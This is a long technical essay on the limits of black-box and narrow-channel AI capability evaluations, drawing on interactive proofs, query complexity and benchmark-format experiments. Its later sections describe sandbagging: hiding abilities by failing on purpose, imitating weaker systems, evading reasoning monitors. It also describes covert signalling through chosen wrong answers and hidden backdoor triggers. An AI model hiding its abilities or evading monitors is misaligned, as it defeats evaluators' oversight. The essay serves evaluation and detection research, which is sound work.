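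In the factoring example, x could be a prime of 1,024 binary digits, and the extractor could check a candidate by dividing the product by it. Suppose a system answers parity questions about this prime with 75% accuracy. An extractor that guesses 13 parities has 2^13 = 8,192 candidates to check. According to the bounds in the notes, it needs about 8.4 million answers from the system to have at least an even chance of finding the prime. At one answer a second, collecting them would take about 97 days.

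The evaluator doesn't have to collect those answers, because twenty parity questions about new products are enough to distinguish a reliable system from a guesser, by the same arithmetic as for the graphs. A system with 75% accuracy would get all 20 right only about 0.3% of the time. The theorem connects success on these questions to the ability to factor.

Finding the prime may require millions of calls to the system, so the theorem doesn't show that the system would produce the factors if asked. An average accuracy of 75% also doesn't show that the system can factor all of the products, because it could reach that average by factoring half of them and guessing the answers for the rest.

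The question must also have a single correct answer. If several strings satisfy f(x) = v, a capable system may find a different one from the verifier's, and its parity answers will look like guesses. A question that asks for the smaller of two primes meets this requirement, but many problems, such as making a timetable without clashes, have many solutions.

### Facts that short proofs cannot establish

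In all these tests of ability, the verifier either knows the answer in advance or can easily check the prover's full solution. Using short replies to convince a verifier of something it doesn't know is harder. The graph protocol shows that one-bit answers are sometimes enough, and complexity theorists have worked out much of what else such answers can prove.

*On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) considers proofs with public randomness, in which the verifier reveals each coin toss as it makes it. If the prover sends b bits in total, an ordinary randomized program can settle the question without the prover, in time that grows exponentially with b log b but only polynomially with the size of the problem. The program samples questions that the verifier might ask, tries every possible reply and estimates how often the best replies would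 convince the verifier. For any fixed b, this is efficient in the theoretical sense, so very short proofs with public randomness cover only problems that the verifier could have solved alone.

This result does not apply to the graph protocol because the coin is secret. To simulate the conversation after a question has been sent, the program would have to work out which coin tosses could have produced the scrambled graph, and this may be as hard as the original problem. In Goldreich and Håstad's result for secret randomness, the program therefore also has access to a device that solves any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

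Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, determined exactly what a prover can establish with one bit, for a certain range of error rates. Let c be the minimum probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and s the maximum probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. If c and s are constants and

1 > c² > s > c/2 > 0,

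then the problems with one-bit proofs are exactly those in a class called statistical zero knowledge, or SZK. For c = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of accepting a false claim (s) | Problems that one-bit proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Only problems that a randomized program can solve efficiently by itself |
| Between 0.45 and 0.81 | Exactly the problems in SZK |
| Above 0.81 but below 0.9 | All problems in SZK, and possibly others |

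The first row holds because a verifier could replace the prover with a coin toss and still get the right bit at least half as often as the prover would. It would accept true claims with a probability of at least 0.45 and false claims with a lower probability, so by repeating the experiment it could tell them apart without the prover. In 2002 it was an open problem whether proofs in the last row could cover anything outside SZK.

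Every other problem in SZK can be translated into one problem in the class. Its input is a pair of programs with random outputs, and the task is to determine whether their output distributions are very different or very similar. The graph problem is a special case in which one program scrambles the first graph and the other scrambles the second. As in the graph problem, the verifier in the one-bit proof runs one of the programs and asks the prover which one it was. If the statistical distance between the distributions is δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best possible prover is right with probability 1/2 + δ/2, which is 83% at a distance of 2/3 and 67% at 1/3. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson proved their theorem by converting every one-bit proof into a question about the distance between two distributions.

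Many practical problems are probably outside SZK. These include the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP and include many problems of scheduling, packing and planning. One example is coloring the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. A prover can show that a graph with 1,000 points has such a coloring by listing the colors, which takes about 1,585 bits. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson gave the first evidence that no interactive proof can be much shorter than an ordinary proof like this one. They showed that if an NP-complete problem had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, and the number of bits from the prover grew only as the logarithm of the problem's size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Complexity theorists consider the collapse of this series of increasingly broad classes of problems highly unlikely.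 The result describes how proofs grow with the size of the problem, so it doesn't set a minimum number of bits for any one graph.

These limits apply when the evaluator wants to rely on the system's answer to a new question. The evaluator can still use one-bit answers to test ability on problems whose solutions it has planted. A narrow channel may therefore be enough for a system to show that it is good at solving a kind of problem, but not enough for it to prove its solution to a problem nobody else has solved.

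Proofs can be much shorter if they need to be sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed that any claim in NP has a proof in which the total communication grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The prover writes out a long proof in a redundant format and sends a short digital fingerprint of it. The verifier then asks to see a few randomly chosen parts of the proof, and the fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the proof after hearing the questions. Computer scientists call such a proof an argument because it is sound only if the prover lacks the computing power to make two proofs with the same fingerprint.

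This assumption is reasonable for most uses of cryptography, but it is more awkward for an evaluator trying to find out how powerful a system is, because a system that could break the fingerprint could also give convincing arguments for false claims. The soundness of the graph protocol doesn't depend on any such limit.

### Evidence of ability and almost nothing else

An interactive proof can convince the verifier that the prover has an ability without revealing the prover's method or anything else of value. A proof is called zero-knowledge if the verifier, once told that the claim is true, could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. The one-bit graph protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier is honest. An honest verifier already knows that the correct reply is the result of its own coin toss, so it could write a realistic record of the conversation by itself.

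Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson note that the verifier can imitate the conversation whenever exactly one reply is acceptable and the verifier can supply that reply itself. The statistical distance between the imitation and the real conversation is at most 1 − c, the rate at which an honest prover fails. If the prover is right 99.9% of the time, the distance is at most 0.001. The verifier therefore gets strong evidence of the prover's ability but learns almost nothing else.

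Yung suggested two uses for such tests. Someone who discovers how to break a widely used cipher could convince its users to replace it without publishing the method. A dealer could let customers test a decryption machine without letting them use the test to decrypt messages for free. A developer of an AI model with a dangerous ability might likewise want to prove that the model has it without revealing the method or letting the evaluator use the ability.

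In the graph protocol, a dishonest verifier could learn more by sending a graph whose origin it doesn't know and using the reply to find out which of the two original graphs matches it. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevent this by making the verifier first show that it knows the answer to its own question. Along with the scrambled graph, the verifier sends a series of test pairs, each containing one scrambled copy of each original, in random order. The prover chooses a random subset of the pairs. For each pair in the subset, the verifier reveals how it made the two copies. For every other pair, it shows how the scrambled graph in its question matches one of the copies. A verifier that had sent a graph of unknown origin could pass all these tests only by guessing the prover's subset in advance. With graphs of ten points there are 100 pairs, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2^100.

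Yung's factoring test uses the same idea. The verifier proves that it knows the factors of each number, and the prover then proves that it knows them too, without either of them revealing the factors. These proofs require much more communication than one bit per question. If the developer trusts the evaluator to ask only questions with known answers, the evaluator can keep the one-bit format.

Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets, but it doesn't stop a prover from deliberately communicating something else. A system that knows all the right answers could send a message of up to one bit per question by choosing which questions to answer wrong. It would then fail the test if the evaluator expects perfect answers.

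### Abilities that fit this kind of test

One-bit proofs of ability work best when the evaluator can easily generate a question together with its only correct answer, but the answer is hard to work out from the question. Besides factoring, Yung mentions computing discrete logarithms and inverting the RSA encryption function, both problems from cryptography. These problems also give the evaluator an almost unlimited supply of new questions.

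An evaluator can use a similar approach outside mathematics, but with weaker guarantees. To test whether a system can find security flaws in software, the evaluator could insert a flaw into one of two copies of a program and ask which copy is unsafe. A correct answer might show only that the system noticed a clumsy edit. Making a harmless edit to the other copy would reduce this problem, but no equivalent of the Goldreich–Levin theorem guarantees that a system that picks the right copy could also find and explain the flaw. An evaluator could also ask about the results of unpublished experiments. These answers are expensive to produce, and each question is useful only until the results come out.

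Persuasion is a poor fit for one-bit tests because the evaluator has no correct answer to prepare. Whether a system can persuade people depends on how they respond to its writing, which the channel keeps them from seeing. The evaluator could show the system two old speeches and ask which one changed more minds, but this would test whether it can predict persuasion, and a system that predicts well may still write unpersuasively.

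Research judgment is hard to test for a different reason. If the evaluator asks which of two research directions is more promising, the right answer may not be known for years, and researchers may never pursue both directions far enough for a fair comparison. The evaluator can instead ask about old decisions whose outcomes are known, but the system may have read about those outcomes.

For a long project, such as designing and building a large piece of software, the main evidence is the finished work, which is too large to send through a one-bit channel. An evaluator could instead ask for one digit of a result known only to people who have completed the same project in secret. But someone would have to do the whole project to prepare the question, and a system that found a shortcut to the digit would also pass.

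## How many questions it takes to rule an ability out

One-bit answers can show that a system has an ability, but the people responsible for a dangerous system often need to know that it lacks one. The effort needed to find out depends on the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. The query complexity of a problem is the number of questions that the best strategy needs in the worst case. Computer scientists who study it usually treat the system as a black box, meaning the evaluator can choose its inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside.

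### Counting the possible systems

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes several kinds of question a learner can ask about an unknown set. With a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. An evaluator does this by trying one input and seeing whether the system succeeds. With an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set and is told either that it is right or where it is wrong. One equivalence query could rule an ability out altogether, but answering it would require already knowing how the AI system responds to every input.

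Suppose the evaluator knows that the system is one of |C| possible systems, and each answer has m options. A series of q answers can come out in at most m^q ways. If m^q is smaller than |C|, at least two of the systems produce the same series, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Identifying the system therefore takes at least

q ≥ log |C| / log m

questions, even if the evaluator chooses each one after hearing the last answer. For a million possible systems, this is 20 yes/no questions, or two questions with 1,024 possible answers each.

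The number of questions needed can be much larger than the counting bound. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a small pattern that makes the classifier assign any image to one particular class. The evaluator has a list of 48 possible classifiers, each with a different trigger, and must find the pattern that works on the one under test. The counting bound for yes/no answers is six questions. But if the evaluator learns only whether a pattern worked, even the best strategy can take 47, because each "no" eliminates just one classifier.

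When the evaluator sees which class the classifier chose, the number of questions falls to 5 for one family of 48 classifiers and 15 for another. In both families, the candidates' answers to any given question are split equally among the labels, so every first question gives the same information on average. The first family needs fewer questions because successive answers keep halving the main group of candidates, whereas in the second an unlucky answer may eliminate only one. Hwang and Seok trained real classifiers that reproduced all the predicted answers. The number of questions depends on the structure of the set of candidates as well as its size. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight measures of this structure.

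### One special input among many

A system with N possible inputs might behave harmlessly on all of them or do something different on exactly one. That makes N + 1 possibilities, so for a million inputs the counting bound is 20 yes/no questions. But an evaluator must test all million inputs to be certain that none is special, because after 999,999 ordinary answers the remaining input could still be the special one.

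Longer answers don't help, because the system responds to all the other inputs in the same way whether or not a special one exists. A ten-page answer to any of them is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence. A wider channel would help only if the special behavior left traces in the answers to other questions, as it did in the class labels of Hwang and Seok's classifiers.

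An evaluator can show that the special behavior exists with one question, if someone tells them which input to try. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry between fields. Mainstream AI researchers demonstrate what a system can do, while alignment researchers, who aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, have to provide evidence that a system can't be made to do certain things, even by people who are trying.

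An evaluator can't try every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), behavioral tests can provide evidence that a model doesn't do certain things under evaluation, but they don't measure what it does outside the tested domain.

### Random trials

An evaluator who doesn't need certainty can try inputs at random. If the behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that q independent trials all miss it is

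(1 − p)^q

If a behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of never seeing it falls to 5% after about 3/p random trials. For a behavior that occurs on one input in 1,000, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an evaluator will first see it after 1,000 trials on average. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 2,996 trials, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. An evaluator who has seen nothing in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the behavior occurs on fewer than about one input in 1,000, but no number of random trials can show that it never occurs.

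This confidence applies only to inputs like those in the test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing but belongs to someone who lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the frequency of the special inputs in testing and δ their frequency in actual use. Let L be the difference in average harm between special and ordinary inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after m random tests, any method of estimating the average harm in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

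(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose snow occurs on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of drives in actual use, and L = 1. After 1,000 test drives, the error is at least 0.11, even though the evaluator only has to distinguish a risk of 0 from a risk of 0.5. The bound doesn't depend on how much the evaluator records about each drive, because a safe car and an unsafe one behave identically without snow.

Srivastava shows that when the special inputs are scattered at random with frequency ε, m questions have at most an mε chance of hitting one, however cleverly the evaluator chooses the questions. But many real risks follow a pattern. An engineer who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, and a few drives may be enough. The bound is most relevant to risks that nobody has thought of.

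If the system cooperates, broad abilities are easier to rule out than narrow ones. A system that can factor large numbers will probably succeed on many of them. If it would succeed on half, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures are strong evidence that it can't factor large numbers.

Even a cooperative system may fail because of how the evaluator set up the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. The model initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. After a project called Naptime gave it better scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

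The success rate p therefore depends on the scaffolding as well as the model. An evaluator who sees a rate of 5% can't tell from that figure whether better scaffolding would raise it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

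### When longer answers save questions

In some systems, the answer to one question reveals a lot about the answers to others. A longer answer can then replace many short ones and can even rule out an ability completely.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) considered an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as a loan applicant's postal code. The simplest model they studied is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and approves the loan if the total is high enough. An auditor who sees only the decisions needs a number of questions proportional to d log(1/ε) to learn the weights of d features to within an error of ε.

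With a counterfactual explanation, the auditor needs only one question. The model's owner returns the decision and the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision. The two applications differ in each feature in proportion to that feature's weight, so if the postal code is the same in both, its weight is zero and the auditor can rule out its use for every applicant. The auditor asks far fewer questions but receives a long answer, with a value for each of the d features.

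A longer answer is not always more useful. Yadav and colleagues also studied anchor explanations, which describe a region of similar cases that get the same decision. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from an accurate anchor beyond the decision itself. Typical anchors were more informative in their experiments. On census income data, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without explanations, and needed fewer than half as many questions.

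For decision trees, which decide by testing one feature at a time, the explanation was the path the model followed. The figures below are averages over 1,000 audits of trees up to 15 levels deep.

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Questions with explanations | Random tests without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

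All these trees did use the feature the auditor was looking for, so the figures measure how many questions it takes to find a feature that is present. To establish that a tree never uses a feature, the auditor may have to explore every branch, which takes a number of questions proportional to the number of nodes.

Numerical answers can have a similar advantage over labels. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) examined commercial services that returned a confidence score with each prediction. A logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, has one unknown weight for each of its d features plus one unknown constant. Each confidence score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen questions recover the whole model. This took 41 questions on average. When the service returned only labels, it took about 2,050,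 or 50 times as many, because the method had to search for the boundary between the two classes.

Someone who has recovered a whole model can inspect it for unwanted behavior. But recovery was harder for small neural networks with 20 hidden units. With confidence scores, it took an average of 5,410 questions to make a copy that matched more than 99.9% of the network's predictions. With labels alone, it took an average of 108,200 questions to make copies that matched about 98 to 99%, and a rare behavior could easily be among the predictions that didn't match.

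The savings also depend on honest answers. Yadav and colleagues note that the auditor can't detect an owner who answers every question from a different model, although a trusted third party could hold the real model and answer instead. An owner might also give true decisions with false explanations. Checking a counterfactual explanation means searching for a closer case with the opposite decision, which can be computationally hard. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that checking whether explanations are consistent can take an impractically large number of questions when a model has many features.

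### Failures that may be deliberate

Yadav and colleagues limit their audits to "testable" properties, meaning that if two models give the same answers to every input, either both have the property or both lack it. Whether a model's decisions depend on a postal code is testable in this sense, but an ability is testable only if the system cooperates. A system that can factor numbers but never does gives the same answers as one that can't, so an evaluator who tried every possible input still wouldn't know which one they were testing.

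Bayes' rule shows how much even a small doubt about cooperation costs. Suppose an incapable system always fails, and a capable one that is trying succeeds with probability p on each question. Let h be the probability that a capable system would hide its ability by failing every time. The likelihood ratio of q failures is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^q

As q increases, this falls toward h but never below it. If h is 10%, no number of failures can reduce the odds that the system has the ability by more than a factor of ten. An evaluator who starts at 50% and assumes p = 1/2 reaches 9.2% after ten failures and 9.1% after a million. If h is 1%, unlimited failures would bring the same evaluator down to about 1%.

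If there is a 10% chance that a system with the ability would hide it, wrong answers can give the evaluator at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of evidence that the ability is absent, however many questions the evaluator asks. Evidence that an ability is present has no such limit, because a system can't fake a success that requires the ability.

### A theory of what evaluators can distinguish

Longer answers could still help if their details reveal that a system is not cooperating. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) gives a mathematical account of when this is possible. It describes each agent, whether evaluator or system under test, by the inputs that agent can tell apart. These distinctions divide all inputs into groups, together called a partition, and the agent responds identically to every input in a group.

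Mahran's example uses 20 solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. The evaluator is a judge who reads only the final answer and so partitions the solutions into ten groups, each with one solution whose reasoning is valid and one whose reasoning is flawed. A system that also reads the reasoning can tell all 20 apart. Its partition is at least as fine as the judge's because it never confuses two solutions that the judge can distinguish.

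In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from that input. If the judge sends a solution with the answer 7, any solution with the answer 7 passes. Mahran proves two main theorems, which apply to this and other tests:

- **Emulation from above.** A system whose partition is at least as fine as the evaluator's can pass any test that the evaluator is able to grade, as long as every question has an acceptable reply. It can also behave exactly like any agent that responds only to the distinctions the evaluator makes. The system that reads the reasoning can therefore answer the judge as if it had not read it.
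- **Detection from below.** A system that confuses two inputs must give both the same reply. If no reply is acceptable for both, it fails at least one of them. A system that misreads 8 as 3 can't pass the judge's echo test on solutions with both answers.

A system that passes the echo test on every input makes every distinction that the evaluator makes, but it may make more, so a pass gives only a lower bound on the system's discrimination. A failure shows that the system can't make some distinction only if the system was trying to pass. Using an evaluator that makes finer distinctions raises the level of discrimination that a pass can establish, but testing the system harder does not.

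A second judge who reads only the reasoning would improve the evaluation, because the two judges together can tell all 20 solutions apart. A cooperative system could then show that it reads the reasoning. But a system that reads the reasoning and keeps replying as if it hadn't would fail on the flawed solutions, just as a system that can't read it would. If the judges treated failure as a sign of concealment, they would also accuse honest but weak systems.

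The echo test requires at least one possible reply for each of the evaluator's groups, so the judge with ten groups needs a channel of at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Over a one-bit channel, the judge could still test particular pairs, for example by asking whether the final answer is 8.

A narrow channel also makes it easier for a system to pass as a weaker one. The stronger system only has to match the weaker one in what reaches the evaluator, and an evaluator who sees only pass or fail can't check whether the mistakes look genuine. A wider channel may expose an imperfect imitation, but not an exact one, which produces the same evidence at any width.

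### How far the theory applies to real systems

Mahran assumes that a system always gives the same reply to the same input and carries no memory from one question to the next. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model that can't tell two inputs apart might pass on both by luck. Mahran shows that the probability of this is at most 1 in 4^m if the evaluator tries each input m times. That limit is 1 in 4 with one try each and about one in a million with ten. Repeated tries therefore make randomness manageable, but the results don't cover agents with memory.

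The one-sided bound also assumes that the evaluator tries every input, which Mahran acknowledges is infeasible. A full pass is itself a claim of absence, since it means the system never confuses two inputs that the evaluator can distinguish. If the system confuses just one pair out of N inputs, it might fail on only one of them, and the evaluator would again have to search for the one input that reveals the failure. A few successes show only that the system can handle those questions.

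The theorem on emulation shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that the system can find it. To do so, the system would need to know how a weaker one behaves, and it might make mistakes. Mahran discusses a 2025 experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel on sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. A monitor read the models' reasoning and answers. When the models didn't know about the monitor, it approved 2 to 6% of the attempts in which they did underperform. When they knew about it and tried to hide the underperformance, it approved 16 to 36%. Most covert attempts still failed, but today's models are stronger than those in the experiment.

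Even an unconvincing imitation of a weak system doesn't prove concealment, because an honest weak system could in principle make the same strange mistakes. The evaluator needs independent knowledge of how honest weak systems behave to treat these mistakes as suspicious.

A more basic limitation is that a model can tell inputs apart without being able to do anything with them. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every prompt, so it passes the echo test even if it understands nothing. We therefore learn little from the detection theorem about what such a model can do. The more useful result for testing abilities is that two systems that behave identically can't be told apart by their behavior. This hardly needs a theory of partitions, but it is enough to support Mahran's conclusion that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe)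 must assume the model is cooperating if it relies only on behavior to show that the model lacks an ability.

### Other evidence that an ability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the concern is misuse by people, an evaluator only has to rule out what those people could get the model to do, not show that an ability is completely absent. This requires evaluators who are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, perhaps because only the evaluators can train it further. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

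In the second case, the evaluator needs reasons to believe that h, the chance of concealment, is low. Incentives could provide one. If a system gains more from a correct answer than from hiding its ability, its failures are probably genuine. But the evaluator would have to know what the system is trying to achieve, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers understand very little about the objectives that systems develop during training. The system may not pursue the reward that its designers intended.

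An evaluator can get more direct evidence by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on examples of the task, and then testing it again. Mahran cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained models to hide abilities and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the abilities back. The theorems still hold, because they concern a fixed system and fine-tuning produces a different one. If the model still fails after training that has recovered hidden abilities in similar models, the evaluator has grounds for lowering h.

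Barnett and Thiergart object that fine-tuning fails for superhuman abilities and new kinds of threat, since people can't provide examples of them. The objection is weaker for tasks such as factoring, where the evaluator can produce any number of examples by multiplying primes, even if no person could factor the results. It is much stronger for abilities that nobody has thought to test, such as finding an unknown type of security flaw.

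Evaluators with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also test for concealment by adding random noise to those weights. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Mahran discusses, did this to models they had told to underperform. Noise normally makes a model worse, but scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks. A rise is evidence of concealment, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty, because the noise may damage the ability as quickly as it disrupts the concealment.

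Reading a model's internals could reveal a special behavior without the input that triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an auditor can often, though not reliably, find a hidden trigger by reading the weights, without running the model. But finding nothing is again harder to interpret. Mahran notes that a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity, can show that the model makes a distinction, but can show that it doesn't only if the probe loses none of the information in that activity.

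Srivastava argues that probes avoid the limits on black-box testing and gives a formula for the number of samples they need. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both special and ordinary inputs, about 15,400 samples from actual use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the average harm in use to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however rare the special inputs were in testing. But an evaluator who can measure harm on samples from actual use can get the same precision without a probe by averaging the harm over 185 of them, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses. The formula therefore shows the value of realistic samples more than that of internal access.

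Independent records can help too. Mahran proves that a system in control of one channel can hide only what all the other channels miss, provided that it can't influence those channels and the evaluator checks that all the channels agree. A log that the system can't edit counts as an independent channel, but an explanation that the system writes alongside its answer doesn't, because the system controls both.

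All of these methods still require assumptions, which developers could at least state. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to identify and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that evaluators have adequately drawn out a model's abilities. If developers couldn't justify these assumptions, development would stop. Under this rule, a developer who claimed that a model lacked a dangerous ability would have to report how many times the model had failed and explain why it was unlikely to be hiding the ability.

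## Experiments that restrict what the model may answer

An evaluator can learn little from a count of a model's failures without knowing what form the answers had to take. When researchers ask the same models the same questions in different formats, the scores can differ by tens of percentage points. Some formats only reduce the information that reaches the evaluator, but others change the task, and a ban on written reasoning reduces what the model can compute.

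### Choosing an answer and writing one

A multiple-choice question limits the model's reply, but it also gives the model a list that contains the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (July 2025), Nikhil Chandak and co-authors measured how much these lists reveal. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items from outside its training set.

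The table below also shows how many bits of evidence one correct answer would provide if a capable system were always right. One figure is for comparison with an incapable system that guesses blindly, and the lower one is for comparison with an incapable system that exploits the options as well as the small model did.

| Benchmark | Options | Score without the question | Evidence if an incapable system guesses | Evidence if it exploits the options |
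|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 1 bit | 0.3 bits |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 2 bits | 0.1 bits |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 2 bits | 1.4 bits |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 3.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 3.3 bits | 1.0 bits |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options per question from four to ten by adding wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. The new options were so easy to tell from the right one that they removed the gain in evidence expected from having more options. The small model's scores are pessimistic figures because it had trained on other items of the same kind. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that sees the question may also ignore the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows how high a score can be without the ability, but not how much of any particular model's score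 came from shortcuts.

A list of possible answers can make a test useless when the right answer is easy to check. If the evaluator with the sealed system offered it 1,024 primes and asked which one divides the product, a system that can't factor could find the answer by dividing the product by each one. The evaluator could avoid this by instead listing the 1,024 possible values of ten binary digits from the middle of the prime, because the system can't check a few digits by themselves.

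Chandak and colleagues also compared multiple choice with "answer matching", in which the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with a reference answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and used a rule-based program to determine which written answers were right. They then measured how well each method agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of its disagreements with the program, it gave Qwen2.5-7B credit for a problem the model got wrong when it had to write the answer. Answer matching scored 0.97, even when the second model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

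In another test, the model was shown one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. Its measured accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the agreement was only 0.43. The method got overall accuracy about right but misjudged many individual problems. It may be good enough for estimating general ability, but it is no use for finding out which problems the model can solve.

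The format also affected how the models ranked. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when they had to write their answers, and the best reached 60%. Several open models dropped, including WizardLM 2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, while some small commercial chat models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. All of these models are now old, but the comparison between formats doesn't depend on their being current.

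Multiple-choice options can help even a model that works the problem out. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solved a question as if it had no options, and tried again if their result wasn't on the list. The models could tell from the list that their result was wrong.

Written answers also have limits. Many questions make sense only with their options or have several correct answers. Removing these questions more than halved the two natural-language benchmarks and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The experiments didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Comparing an answer with a reference can also be harder than checking it directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop, but comparing the reply with a reference graph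 may require working out whether one is a relabeling of the other.

### Final answers and full arguments

A model that writes its own final answer may still have reached it through faulty reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a correct answer provides about 10 bits of evidence against blind guessing. But a contestant can often find the number by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

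*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models of the time on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Such models had already performed impressively on contests like AIME, which grade only the final answer. Grading the whole argument revealed "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs.

That gap was short-lived. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark written proofs (cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cited formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal proof of the generalized Riemann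 hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. The 2025 olympiad grading is now useful mainly for showing how much a final answer can hide.

The proof checker Lean tests every step of an argument and then accepts or rejects it, so its result is one bit. A mark for a correct final answer is also one bit, but Lean's result is far better evidence that a system can prove things, because an incapable system has almost no chance of getting a false argument accepted. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the system's work the grading covers. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which Lean cannot do.

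Marking only the final answer can also underrate a model. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models failed at simple text procedures, nearly all of them from the smallest models. In 42 cases, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer. An evaluator who saw only the answer would conclude that the model couldn't do the procedure, while one who read the working would conclude that it could but had made a mistake at the end.

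The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) starts with physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. It keeps only those that require an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely, and that need several steps of physical reasoning. Of the 99 questions left, close review found 16 with a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

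If one answer key in six is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will still be marked wrong on about one in six. A single "incorrect" can therefore reduce the odds that a system has the ability by at most a factor of six, even if a system with the ability would never err. The faulty questions can still help detect whether a system has seen the keys, because one that repeatedly matches the wrong keys probably has.

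### Permission to say "I don't know"

Letting a model decline to answer a question with four options raises the bandwidth from 2 bits to about 2.3. A model that knows 40% of the answers and has to guess the rest will score about 55%. If it were allowed to decline, it could answer the 40% correctly and decline the rest.

A correct answer also becomes stronger evidence of ability when an incapable model guesses less often. If such a model always guesses among four options, it is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 4. If it guesses on only one in ten of the questions it can't answer, it is right on 2.5% of them, and the maximum ratio rises to 40. The evaluator has to know how often such a model guesses, which varies a great deal.

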